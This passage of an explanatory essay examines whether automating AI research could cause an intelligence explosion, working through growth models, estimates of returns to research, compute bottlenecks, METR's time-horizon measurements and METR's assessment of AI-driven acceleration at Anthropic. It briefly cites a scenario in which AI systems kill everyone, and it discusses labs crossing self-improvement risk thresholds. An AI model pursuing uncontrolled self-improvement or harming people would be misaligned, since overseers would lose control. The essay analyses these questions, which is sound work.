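The technical paper dates from June 2020 but went into an online archive in May 2026, so some readers may mistake 2047 for a new estimate.

### Old data and the recent slowdown

Nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE. Roodman's series starts at $1.6 billion a year, which is 4 million people times a subsistence income of $400, and his next figure comes 5,000 years later. He quotes a standard collection of population estimates: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

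These errors may matter less than one would think. Output has risen about 46,000-fold since the first estimate, so the overall acceleration remains even if that figure is wrong by a factor of two. The exact date is less reliable. *End of the world in 2026?*, a physics blog post with an interactive version of von Foerster's curve, points out that a curve reaching infinity around 2100 also fits the population data reasonably well. Since one can't tell by eye whether 2026 or 2100 fits better, the method gives weak support to any particular decade.

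The slowdown is a bigger problem for the model because it appears in the more reliable data. Growth in world population peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved. World output has also grown more slowly and steadily over the past fifty years than the model implies. The four most recent points that Roodman tested, all since 1990, were unusually low, while those for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were unusually high. If the model were right, highs and lows would be scattered at random. Their clustering makes the industrial revolution look like a real break, as it does in Hanson's version.

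Others date the change in trend even earlier. *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research* (2017) plots one divided by world output, which turns the curve for *b* = 1 into a straight line sloping down to zero. The historical data follow this line closely until the early 1900s, then bend away from it. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports a close fit to the same kind of curve, but its data end in 1973.

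Roodman replies that history contains other slowdowns, each of which ended in a burst of innovation, and that this one could be a pause lasting a century or so. He may be right, but if pauses can last a century, the date of the explosion can also be wrong by a century, so his reply defends the general pattern but not the 2047 date. His smooth curve rises from $74 trillion in 2019 to $500 trillion in 2037, which requires average growth of about 11 percent a year. NL4WorldBank's *Global economic resilience masks an uneven growth outlook* gives 2.7 percent for 2025 and a forecast of about the same through 2027. It measures output somewhat differently, but the difference is far too small to explain the gap.

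### Fewer children, more machines

The slowdown most likely happened because people stopped having more children as they got richer. For most of history, a better way to grow wheat produced more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. Then fertility fell as incomes rose, a change known as the demographic transition, so extra output no longer led to more inventors.

Davidson argues that this explains both the long acceleration and its end. In the growth models he finds most plausible, new ideas get harder to find, so an economy needs an exponentially growing population just to keep growing exponentially. If output also increases the population, growth speeds up. If it doesn't, growth stays steady at best, which is roughly what has happened since 1880. Human population growth won't restart the feedback loop, since the United Nations projection in *The Great Filter hypothesis*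 (2026) shows the population peaking at 10.3 billion in 2084.

Alexander (2019) describes the fall in population growth as the cancellation of the singularity and suggests that AI could bring it back by turning money into researchers. A company can't spend its profits on raising more human scientists, but it could buy chips to run more copies of an AI scientist, and installing chips takes much less time than raising a child. The historical record seems most useful as a reason to expect faster growth once machines can do research. It doesn't indicate when they will be able to, so someone who doubts that AGI is possible before 2100 could accept the whole argument and still hold that view.

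Roodman fitted his model to figures for economic output, nearly all of them from before the first computer. The model contains no information about machines, so its date of 2047 would be just as well supported if nobody had ever studied AI. AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave the same year for HLMI, but the two results don't corroborate each other because they date different events. Roodman's 2047 is the year output becomes infinite, which is impossible.

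Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. He points out that new inventions take time to spread, and that such delays are enough to keep output finite, though it could still become enormous. When he added natural resources to a version of the model, explosive growth used them up and the economy collapsed. He concludes that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that if it does take off again, AI is the most plausible cause.

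Even then, the date of the takeoff could be far from the date of AGI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects scenarios from people who expect superhuman AI and finds no agreement about output. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks growth could reach 30 percent a year or more by the end of this decade. Eliezer Yudkowsky mainly expects growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until the machines kill everyone, in which case the statistics would give no warning.

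## Whether self-improvement would accelerate: the theory

Economic history gives some reason to expect faster growth once machines do research. But AI research might slow down if each improvement makes the next one much harder to find, or if AI researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Recent work studies this with a small growth model in which progress accelerates if one number, *r*, is above 1 and fades if it is below. The central estimates put *r* above 1, but they are rough enough that the true value could be lower than that.

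### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Good's argument requires each machine to design a better one. Chalmers pointed out in 2010 that an explosion also requires the improvements to stay large. He supplied the missing premise, the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its human designers, and each machine designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the fiftieth machine will be more than 100 times as intelligent as those designers.

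Chalmers thought denying this thesis was the most promising way to resist the argument. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Each machine might also improve on the last by less and less. He doubted improvements would shrink this way early on, because small differences between people seem to make a large difference to what they design. For example, Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while most people invent nothing important. This example is weak evidence, since Turing is famous because his work succeeded. When Chalmers replied to his commentators two years later, he was mildly disappointed that none of them had focused on the thesis.

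The thesis also leaves out how long each generation takes. If every generation takes a year, gains of 10 percent produce steady exponential growth. The growth rate rises only if the generations get shorter or the gains get larger. Since intelligence has no agreed unit, nobody can check whether a machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designers. Later researchers have mostly replaced intelligence with something they can measure.

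### The feedback model

Let *S* be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a fixed set of computers can do, and let *R* be the research effort that goes into improving it. The standard model, which comes from the economics of innovation, is

growth rate of *S* = *k* × *R*^λ × *S*^(−β)

where *k* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. Economists usually put it at 1 or below, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

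While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose AI takes over all of it and the supply of computers stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient then lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *S*, and the equation becomes

growth rate of *S* = constant × *S*^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, so that *r* = λ/β is above 1. This ratio, the returns to research effort, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If *r* is 1.2, a doubling of research input leads to 1.2 doublings of software efficiency, which more than doubles the research effort, and growth speeds up. If *r* is 0.8, the same doubling leads to only 0.8 doublings of software efficiency, and growth slows down.

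With β at 1 and λ at 1.2, each doubling of *S* takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the tenth takes about three and a half months, and infinitely many doublings fit into 7.7 years. With λ at 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, so the tenth takes about three and a half years, though software never stops improving.

As in Roodman's model of the economy, the infinity after 7.7 years shows only that the equation must stop being accurate before then. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anybody in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. The important question is how far *S* can rise before physical limits, or limits on how good an algorithm can be, push *r* below 1.

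Ord also points out that this is a model of an efficiency explosion, in which the number of AI workers grows but none is smarter than the first. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the workers could also try to make their successors more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

### Estimating *r*

If research effort and software both grow at steady rates for long enough, *r* is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if software doubles every three years and the number of researchers doubles every four, *r* is 4/3.

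*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, is often cited as evidence against an explosion. It showed that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. But over those four decades, chip density doubled about 21 times and research effort doubled only about four times, which makes *r* roughly 5. For the American economy as a whole, the paper's figures imply an *r* of about a third. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, so that finding alone does not determine whether *r* is above 1.

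The chip figure is too high for an explosion driven by software alone, because Bloom and colleagues counted research spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. Such an explosion would multiply the researchers but not their equipment.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied the model to AI in 2025 for Forethought, a research group in Oxford. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, they drew on estimates from several kinds of software and concluded that *r* is probably above 1, so full automation of AI research would probably make progress accelerate even without more computers. In a companion analysis, Davidson and Tom Houlden used values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a midpoint of 1.2. They gave a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and a 20 percent chance that it would produce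 more than ten. These probabilities depend heavily on their judgement about the model's inputs.

The most prominent recent assessment is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published it on 28 September 2026 with CASP, a group at the University of Cambridge. It has more than twenty authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper is not an independent check on Forethought's work.

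Chan and colleagues rely on estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 by comparing past improvements in training efficiency with the number of people publishing in each of three areas of AI research. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the ranges they consider 90 percent likely to contain the true value are wide. These ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last is entirely above 1.

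Averaged across the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for software alone, and find that progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. By the same arithmetic, *S* would become infinite only two months later, at which point the equation must fail.

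The λ of 1.40 looks suspicious. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, when duplicated work should make the gain less than double. Taken literally, it would mean that a thousandfold increase in researchers speeds progress up about 16,000-fold. If λ is capped at 1 and *r* stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. That is still fast, so the more important question is why the estimate of λ is so high.

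One likely reason is computing power, which grew rapidly over the same years. Suppose the number of researchers doubled twice while software efficiency doubled three times. Crediting the researchers with all the progress gives an *r* of 1.5. If half the progress came from more computers for experiments, the right figure is 0.75, which is too low for an explosion. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this bias would make existing estimates too high for a world in which the supply of computers barely grows.

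Other errors could make estimates of *r* too low. Most estimates omit improvements made after the main stage of training, such as extra training on particular skills or better tools for the finished model. They also treat a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace a brilliant one. Counting authors can make the estimate too high or too low, depending on which neighbouring fields one includes. An *r* somewhat above 1 seems a reasonable central guess, but it isn't safe to assume that *r* will stay above 1 when the conditions that produced the data no longer hold.

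### Too few computers for experiments

To find out whether a change improves a model, researchers usually have to train one model with the change and another without it. AI systems doing this research would need computing power for these experiments as well as for running themselves. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and an AI system uses about 500,000 on a research task that takes a person a working day. That implies the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for uncertainty, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. The calculation leaves out the computing power that millions of AI researchers would need for their experiments.

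How much that matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Let *L* be research labour and *C* the computing available for experiments, with both set to 1 today. If each counts equally, a common formula for their combined effect is

*R* = [½ *L*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ *C*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The table keeps *C* at 1 and changes only the labour:

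| σ | A tenth of today's labour | 10 times | 1,000 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 4.3 | 266 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Near 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is below 1, even an infinite number of researchers cannot raise *R* above a fixed ceiling. Near that ceiling, *R* no longer grows as *S* does, so progress slows no matter how favourable *r* seemed.

The table also shows a weakness in one of Chan and colleagues' arguments. To make large speed-ups plausible, they ask readers to imagine today's researchers being ten times fewer or slower, which would surely slow progress dramatically. But even when σ is 0.5, losing nine tenths of the researchers cuts research by more than 80 percent, although having ten times as many less than doubles it.

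Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first attempt to measure σ for leading AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They looked at how companies divided their spending between researchers and computers as the relative cost of the two changed. A company that buys many more computers and relatively less labour when computers become cheaper is treating the two as substitutes. With their baseline model, they found strong substitution, which would allow an explosion. With an alternative model, which accounts for the possibility that experiments may have to grow along with the largest training runs, they estimated σ to be near zero.

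The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments are good enough. If full-scale experiments are needed, more efficient software doesn't let a company run more of them. Suppose a company's computers can handle twenty full-scale experiments a year. If software becomes twice as efficient, each experiment produces a better model but still uses a twentieth of the company's computing for the year.

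Researchers who think an explosion is possible reply that full-scale experiments are often unnecessary. Scaling laws already let developers predict the performance of a large model from much smaller ones, and AI researchers might get better at such predictions. They could also choose their experiments more carefully or work on ideas that need little computing. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a difficult case for this argument because its gains are large when developers train with a lot of computing power and fairly small when they don't. A research programme that ran only small experiments might have passed it over.

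Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing mixed. That seems right, and it makes σ at least as important as *r*. Whitfill and Wu had little data, especially on wages and on how much computing went to research, and they plan randomised experiments to measure σ directly.

### Tasks and delays that don't shrink

A single research task that AI cannot do limits the speedup, much as a shortage of computers does. If a project takes 100 days and AI does 90 days of the work instantly, people still need ten days for the rest, so the project goes only ten times faster. Making the AI a thousand times cheaper would not shorten the project further, but AI that could also do half of the remaining work would cut it to five days.

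*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this difference into the model. Better technology lets a given set of computers do more research, and it separately shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. That share matters a lot because extra work on one task cannot make up for neglect of another. The paper leaves out shortages of computing for training and for experiments, so its conditions for an explosion cover only one of the two obstacles. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes both, along with the computing needed to run the AI researchers. Any of these shortages weakens the loop by weakening the link between more capable AI and better algorithms.

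Some steps also take a fixed amount of time. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time needed to go once around the loop. In the equation for *S*, every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next, but a real AI system cannot help with research until it is built. Ord shows that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the generation time has any lower limit, even a second, this is impossible however much each generation improves on the last.

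Training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers can shorten this by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, and Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that make training itself faster. Ord expects such gains to run out eventually. He finds it plausible that growth would start at the pace human researchers can manage, speed up as AI shortens the self-improvement loop, settle at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and flatten out as software approaches its limits. This would be an explosion in the ordinary sense of the word, but it would last only while the loop kept getting shorter.

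### Help from hardware

If software alone has an *r* below 1, AI could still accelerate progress by improving chips as well. In a simplified model where research effort depends on both software and hardware, each doubling of that effort leads to *r*(software) doublings of software and *r*(hardware) doublings of hardware. These doublings add up, so growth accelerates if the two *r* values sum to more than 1, as 0.8 for software and 0.4 for hardware would.

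Davidson and three economists work out the general condition for any number of linked fields in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). They also include an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Chan and colleagues cite this work for the finding that automating both hardware and software research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion, even though some tasks remain hard to automate. Nobody has measured how many tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they will slow the rest.

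Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates the feedback loops by what AI improves: software, chip technology, or chip production. Software improvements can be used almost at once, while a better chip may take years to reach production because it needs a factory. An explosion that needed hardware would therefore start more slowly, and more people would see it coming. It would also eventually overcome the compute bottleneck by producing the additional computers needed.

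### Thorstad's and Chollet's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines the version of the hypothesis in which the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents grows at an accelerating rate and this causes a break in human history. He considers this an extraordinary claim whose supporters haven't provided sufficiently strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow down instead.

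Thorstad's argument that good ideas become harder to find is a claim about β, which the model already includes. It would defeat the hypothesis only if β were larger than λ. The chip industry shows that a field can need many more researchers every decade and still have an *r* well above 1, so he would need evidence about AI in particular. The estimates from Ho and Whitfill are the best available evidence of that kind, and they are slightly against his argument.

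His argument about bottlenecks is stronger, because a low σ or a few stubborn tasks can stop the acceleration whatever *r* is. He is also right that physical resources must run out, but this limits how far an explosion can go and has little bearing on whether one begins. A limit reached after a tenfold improvement in software would be decisive, but one reached after a millionfold improvement would hardly matter.

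Thorstad's most interesting objection is that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear growth in performance. Chess programs have gained rating points at a roughly steady rate while the computers running them became exponentially faster. But as Ord explains, chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, and 800 points to a hundred to one, so the same record is linear in rating points but exponential in the odds of winning. It shows that intelligence grows slowly only if rating points are the right scale for intelligence, and nobody has established that they are. Supporters of the hypothesis have the same problem, because a rise in *S* doesn't show that general intelligence, the quantity Thorstad considers, is accelerating.

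François Chollet, an AI researcher known for his ARC puzzles, argued against an explosion in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always adapted to particular problems and surroundings, so improving a brain without improving everything around it achieves little. He thought most human ability lies in books, tools and institutions. He added that self-improving systems already exist, such as science, which produces knowledge and instruments that help scientists. Yet he saw only steady progress in science, despite exponentially growing numbers of researchers.

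The last point is the easiest to test against the model. Scientific discoveries help scientists but don't directly create more of them. The number of researchers depends on birth rates, universities and budgets, so the link that makes *R* rise in proportion to *S* has been weak. Automation would make that link much stronger, so steady progress in the past is weak evidence of how progress would go after automation. His reading also depends on the measure, as Thorstad's does. The computing needed to train a language model to a given standard has fallen exponentially, by about a factor of three a year in Epoch AI's figures.

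Chollet's point about surroundings is stronger. An AI researcher's surroundings are its computers, its data and the feedback that shows whether an idea worked. In programming and mathematics, AI systems can generate their own problems and check the answers. Chan and colleagues expect other fields, such as biology, to depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. Ord suspects that even with unlimited computing power, current designs might remain weak wherever answers can't be scored cleanly. An intelligence explosion could therefore produce AI that far surpasses people at AI research and mathematics but is ordinary in some other fields.

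Chollet later defined intelligence as the ability to learn many different skills efficiently, in a 2019 paper that Ord discusses. By that definition, software that learns more from the same data and computing is closer to being more intelligent, provided the gain extends to new kinds of skill. Part of what the model measures might then count as intelligence after all.

Better data may not settle these disputes. A workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus among experts on whether further automation would make AI progress accelerate or level off. The participants held different assumptions about how AI research works, and each side could interpret the same new evidence as consistent with its own view.

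### From AGI to superintelligence

The time between AGI and superintelligence depends on *r*, the starting pace, and how much better software has to become. Nobody knows the last of these, so the table uses two guesses, a thousandfold and a millionfold improvement in efficiency. It counts time from the point when AI does all AI research. It assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, that β is 1, and that computing power is never a bottleneck.

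| *r* | 1,000-fold | Millionfold | Millionfold, if no doubling takes less than a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28 years | About 930 years | The same |
| 0.8 | 7.6 years | 38 years | The same |
| 1.0 | 3.8 years | 7.5 years | The same |
| 1.2 | 2.2 years | 2.7 years | 3.0 years |
| 1.4 | 17 months | 18 months | 2.4 years |
| 1.9 | 10 months | 10 months | 2.1 years |

If *r* is below 1, acceleration can't last, but superintelligence could still arrive within a lifetime. Chalmers claimed only that superintelligence would follow within decades, and at an *r* of 0.8 even the millionfold improvement takes less than 40 years. At 0.5 it takes many generations, unless new hardware helps.

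The starting pace in the table may also be too slow, because it assumes that millions of AI researchers begin at the speed of today's human teams. If they began five times as fast, every entry in the first two columns would be a fifth as long. At an *r* of 0.8, progress would slow from the first day, but it would not fall back to today's pace until software had become about 3,000 times as efficient. People living through those years would probably call it an explosion, even though it counts as fading in the model.

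Above 1, the exact value matters less than it seems. At 1.9, the tenth doubling would take about half a day, which is implausible if each doubling requires a new training run. If a doubling has to take at least a month, the millionfold improvement would arrive less than a year sooner at 1.9 than at 1.2. The length of the loop then determines the pace, which is why Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report the length of theirs.

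Vinge's hard takeoff of a few hundred hours is faster than anything in the table. It would require an *r* near the top of the estimates, a starting pace more than ten times today's, and AI systems that could rebuild themselves in hours without waiting for experiments. For a gap of one to ten years, an *r* close to 1 is enough, as long as the AI researchers have the computers they need.

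## Measurements of AI doing AI research

It is unclear in theory whether research would speed up as AI takes over more of it, but people can now observe part of the process. In November 2026 the research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, mostly because of AI. METR has also tracked the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, which has doubled every few months. Both measurements rely mainly on tasks with clear right answers, so people disagree about what they imply for AGI.

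### The time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It works as follows:

1. People with relevant expertise do each task, and METR records how long they take. The original tasks were all in software or research and took people between one second and 16 hours.
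2. The model attempts the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.

If a task takes a person time *t*, the curve gives the chance of success as

P(*t*) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)ˢ]

where *s* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50 percent, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the task, and the model itself may finish much sooner than a person would.

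| Model | Date | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values are METR's estimates from January 2026. A correction two months later cut the values for recent models by up to 20 percent.

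Requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon a lot. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also tracks the 80 percent horizon, which was 3.1 hours for the early version of Mythos. If its 50 percent horizon were exactly 16 hours, the curve through those two points would reach 99 percent success only for tasks of about four minutes. The fit is much less trustworthy that far from the middle of the curve, but it shows why a 16-hour horizon doesn't make a model a reliable replacement for someone who works 16 hours unsupervised.

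METR considers time horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Few of the tasks are that long, so these estimates depend on a handful of results. Once a model completes nearly all the tasks, horizons of 20 and 60 hours would produce almost the same score. Longer tasks would solve this, but METR would have to pay skilled people to spend weeks on each one.

### A month of work

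METR first found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. The doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a doubling time of roughly four months.

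These figures differ mainly because they start from different dates. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon doubled about every five and a half months. Over the following year, it doubled about every three and a half months. Anyone who extends the trend has to decide whether the recent pace will last.

Suppose the question is when AI will complete a task that takes a person a month. METR's Megan Kinniment counts a working month as 167 hours, according to 張 (2025), in *美智庫：AI模型每7個月能力翻倍 失控恐瓦解民主*. If the horizon is *h* now and doubles every *D* months, the wait is

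*D* × log₂(167 / *h*)

Going from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings, and going from 3.1 hours takes 5.8. Counting from March 2026 gives these dates:

| Success rate | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| 80 percent | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |

In mid-2025, METR's trend, in which the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles about every seven months, implied that models would reach a 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks in early 2030. The projected date is now earlier because newer models have exceeded that trend.

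The calculation covers only tasks like METR's. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other abilities, including self-driving and operating a computer, because AI is much better at some kinds of task than others. If AI's time horizon for some kind of work is fifty times shorter but grows at the same rate, AI reaches any given task length 5.6 doublings later, a delay of two to three years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) criticized people for taking METR's trend as proof of AGI within five years, when the study provided little evidence about AGI.

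Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* challenges METR's trend more directly, using figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. The length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer has to be able to mark the answers, while real work is messy.

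This is good evidence that METR's horizons exaggerate what AI can do in an actual job. It is weaker evidence about the growth rate, since four months is a short period and researchers may have started giving AI harder tasks of the same length. Naam also has little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail.

### What the companies report

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its products and research systems in May 2026. The share was below 5 percent before the company released a preview of Claude Code, its programming tool, in early 2025. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that code output per person also rose about eightfold. But researchers may still wait just as long for their experiments, so research isn't necessarily eight times faster.

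In September 2026 Anthropic published a more direct index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes a calculation by Benjamin Todd that extends this trend. It suggests that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The projection rests on only six months of data. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, and the work Claude already leads may be the easiest to hand over.

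Anthropic nevertheless reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. Both findings could be right, because having AI lead a quarter of the work speeds up overall progress only if that work was limiting it.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-specified research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A chart in OpenAI's report, which Willison (2026) discusses, shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. OpenAI's researchers evidently find agents worth paying for, but the chart doesn't measure what they discover. The blogger therandomarchivist,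 in *2027*, reports that OpenAI has since rated a newer model, Astra 6.2, "High" for AI self-improvement.

All these figures come from companies that chose what to measure. Fast improvement in AI impresses investors but alarms regulators, so it isn't clear whether the companies would rather overstate or understate it.

### Tests by outsiders

A randomised trial is the cleanest way to measure a speed-up. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19 percent longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

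The AI tools in that trial are now old, and METR has found the trial hard to repeat. In a February progress report, METR (2026) explains that some developers withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up. This excludes the tasks on which AI helps most, so AI looks less useful than it is. Many developers also now run agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on any one task a poor measure of AI's effect. METR is therefore changing the design, and no trial gives a reliable figure for current models.

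Other tests have agents work on a research problem on their own. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished research for NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the results in both case studies. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases are a very small sample, and researchers may be harsh judges of someone else's answer to their own question.

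METR found something similar in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, and that people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1 percent gain. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the March 2026 record, and they made only small contributions. This was a hard test, because people had probably already found any easy improvements.

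Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI research agent to a robot picking apples in an orchard. The robot picks all the apples it can reach, which saves people work but leaves the high ones. An agent may similarly make quick progress on a problem and then stall, so extrapolating from its early progress would exaggerate its contribution. A better agent reaches higher, so its useful contribution depends on how many apples hang between its reach and a person's.

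Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven other economists examine the whole feedback loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. A METR (2026) note on the paper says its purpose is to learn whether to expect capabilities to grow faster than they have over the past five years. AI already helps to improve AI, but Cunningham and colleagues find that the gains don't yet feed back strongly enough to keep progress accelerating without growth in other inputs, such as chips and staff.

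### METR's study of Anthropic

Most of these tests cover a single task or project. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR tried to measure the effect across a whole company. Anthropic gave METR access to internal surveys, training compute data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

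The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR lists Anthropic's unusually slow start as one reason it might be overestimating the acceleration. If Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, its doubled pace isn't evidence that the whole field has sped up as much.

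METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Taken literally, this estimate means that Anthropic now progresses at twice its old pace but would progress at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help, so AI makes its progress about 70 percent faster. Earlier in the year, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubted that AI's help with research explained the first signs of a jump and thought a larger model was a more plausible cause. METR agrees that other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

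Anthropic's staff reported a far larger effect. In informal polls and interviews, those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and the 2025 trial showed that people can badly misjudge their own speed. Much of the gap could also be due to steps that AI has barely sped up.

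METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments. It isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it saw more data. The finding bears directly on the dispute about σ, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster.

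METR also disagreed with Anthropic's August risk report, which it judged "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, went further, writing that Anthropic seems to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

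A doubling is far below the tenfold speed-up that AI Impacts asks researchers about. It also doesn't show that *r* is above 1, because a steady doubling could come from a fixed amount of help. METR was told that most of the gain comes from AI assisting people, although it saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

### From trends to dates

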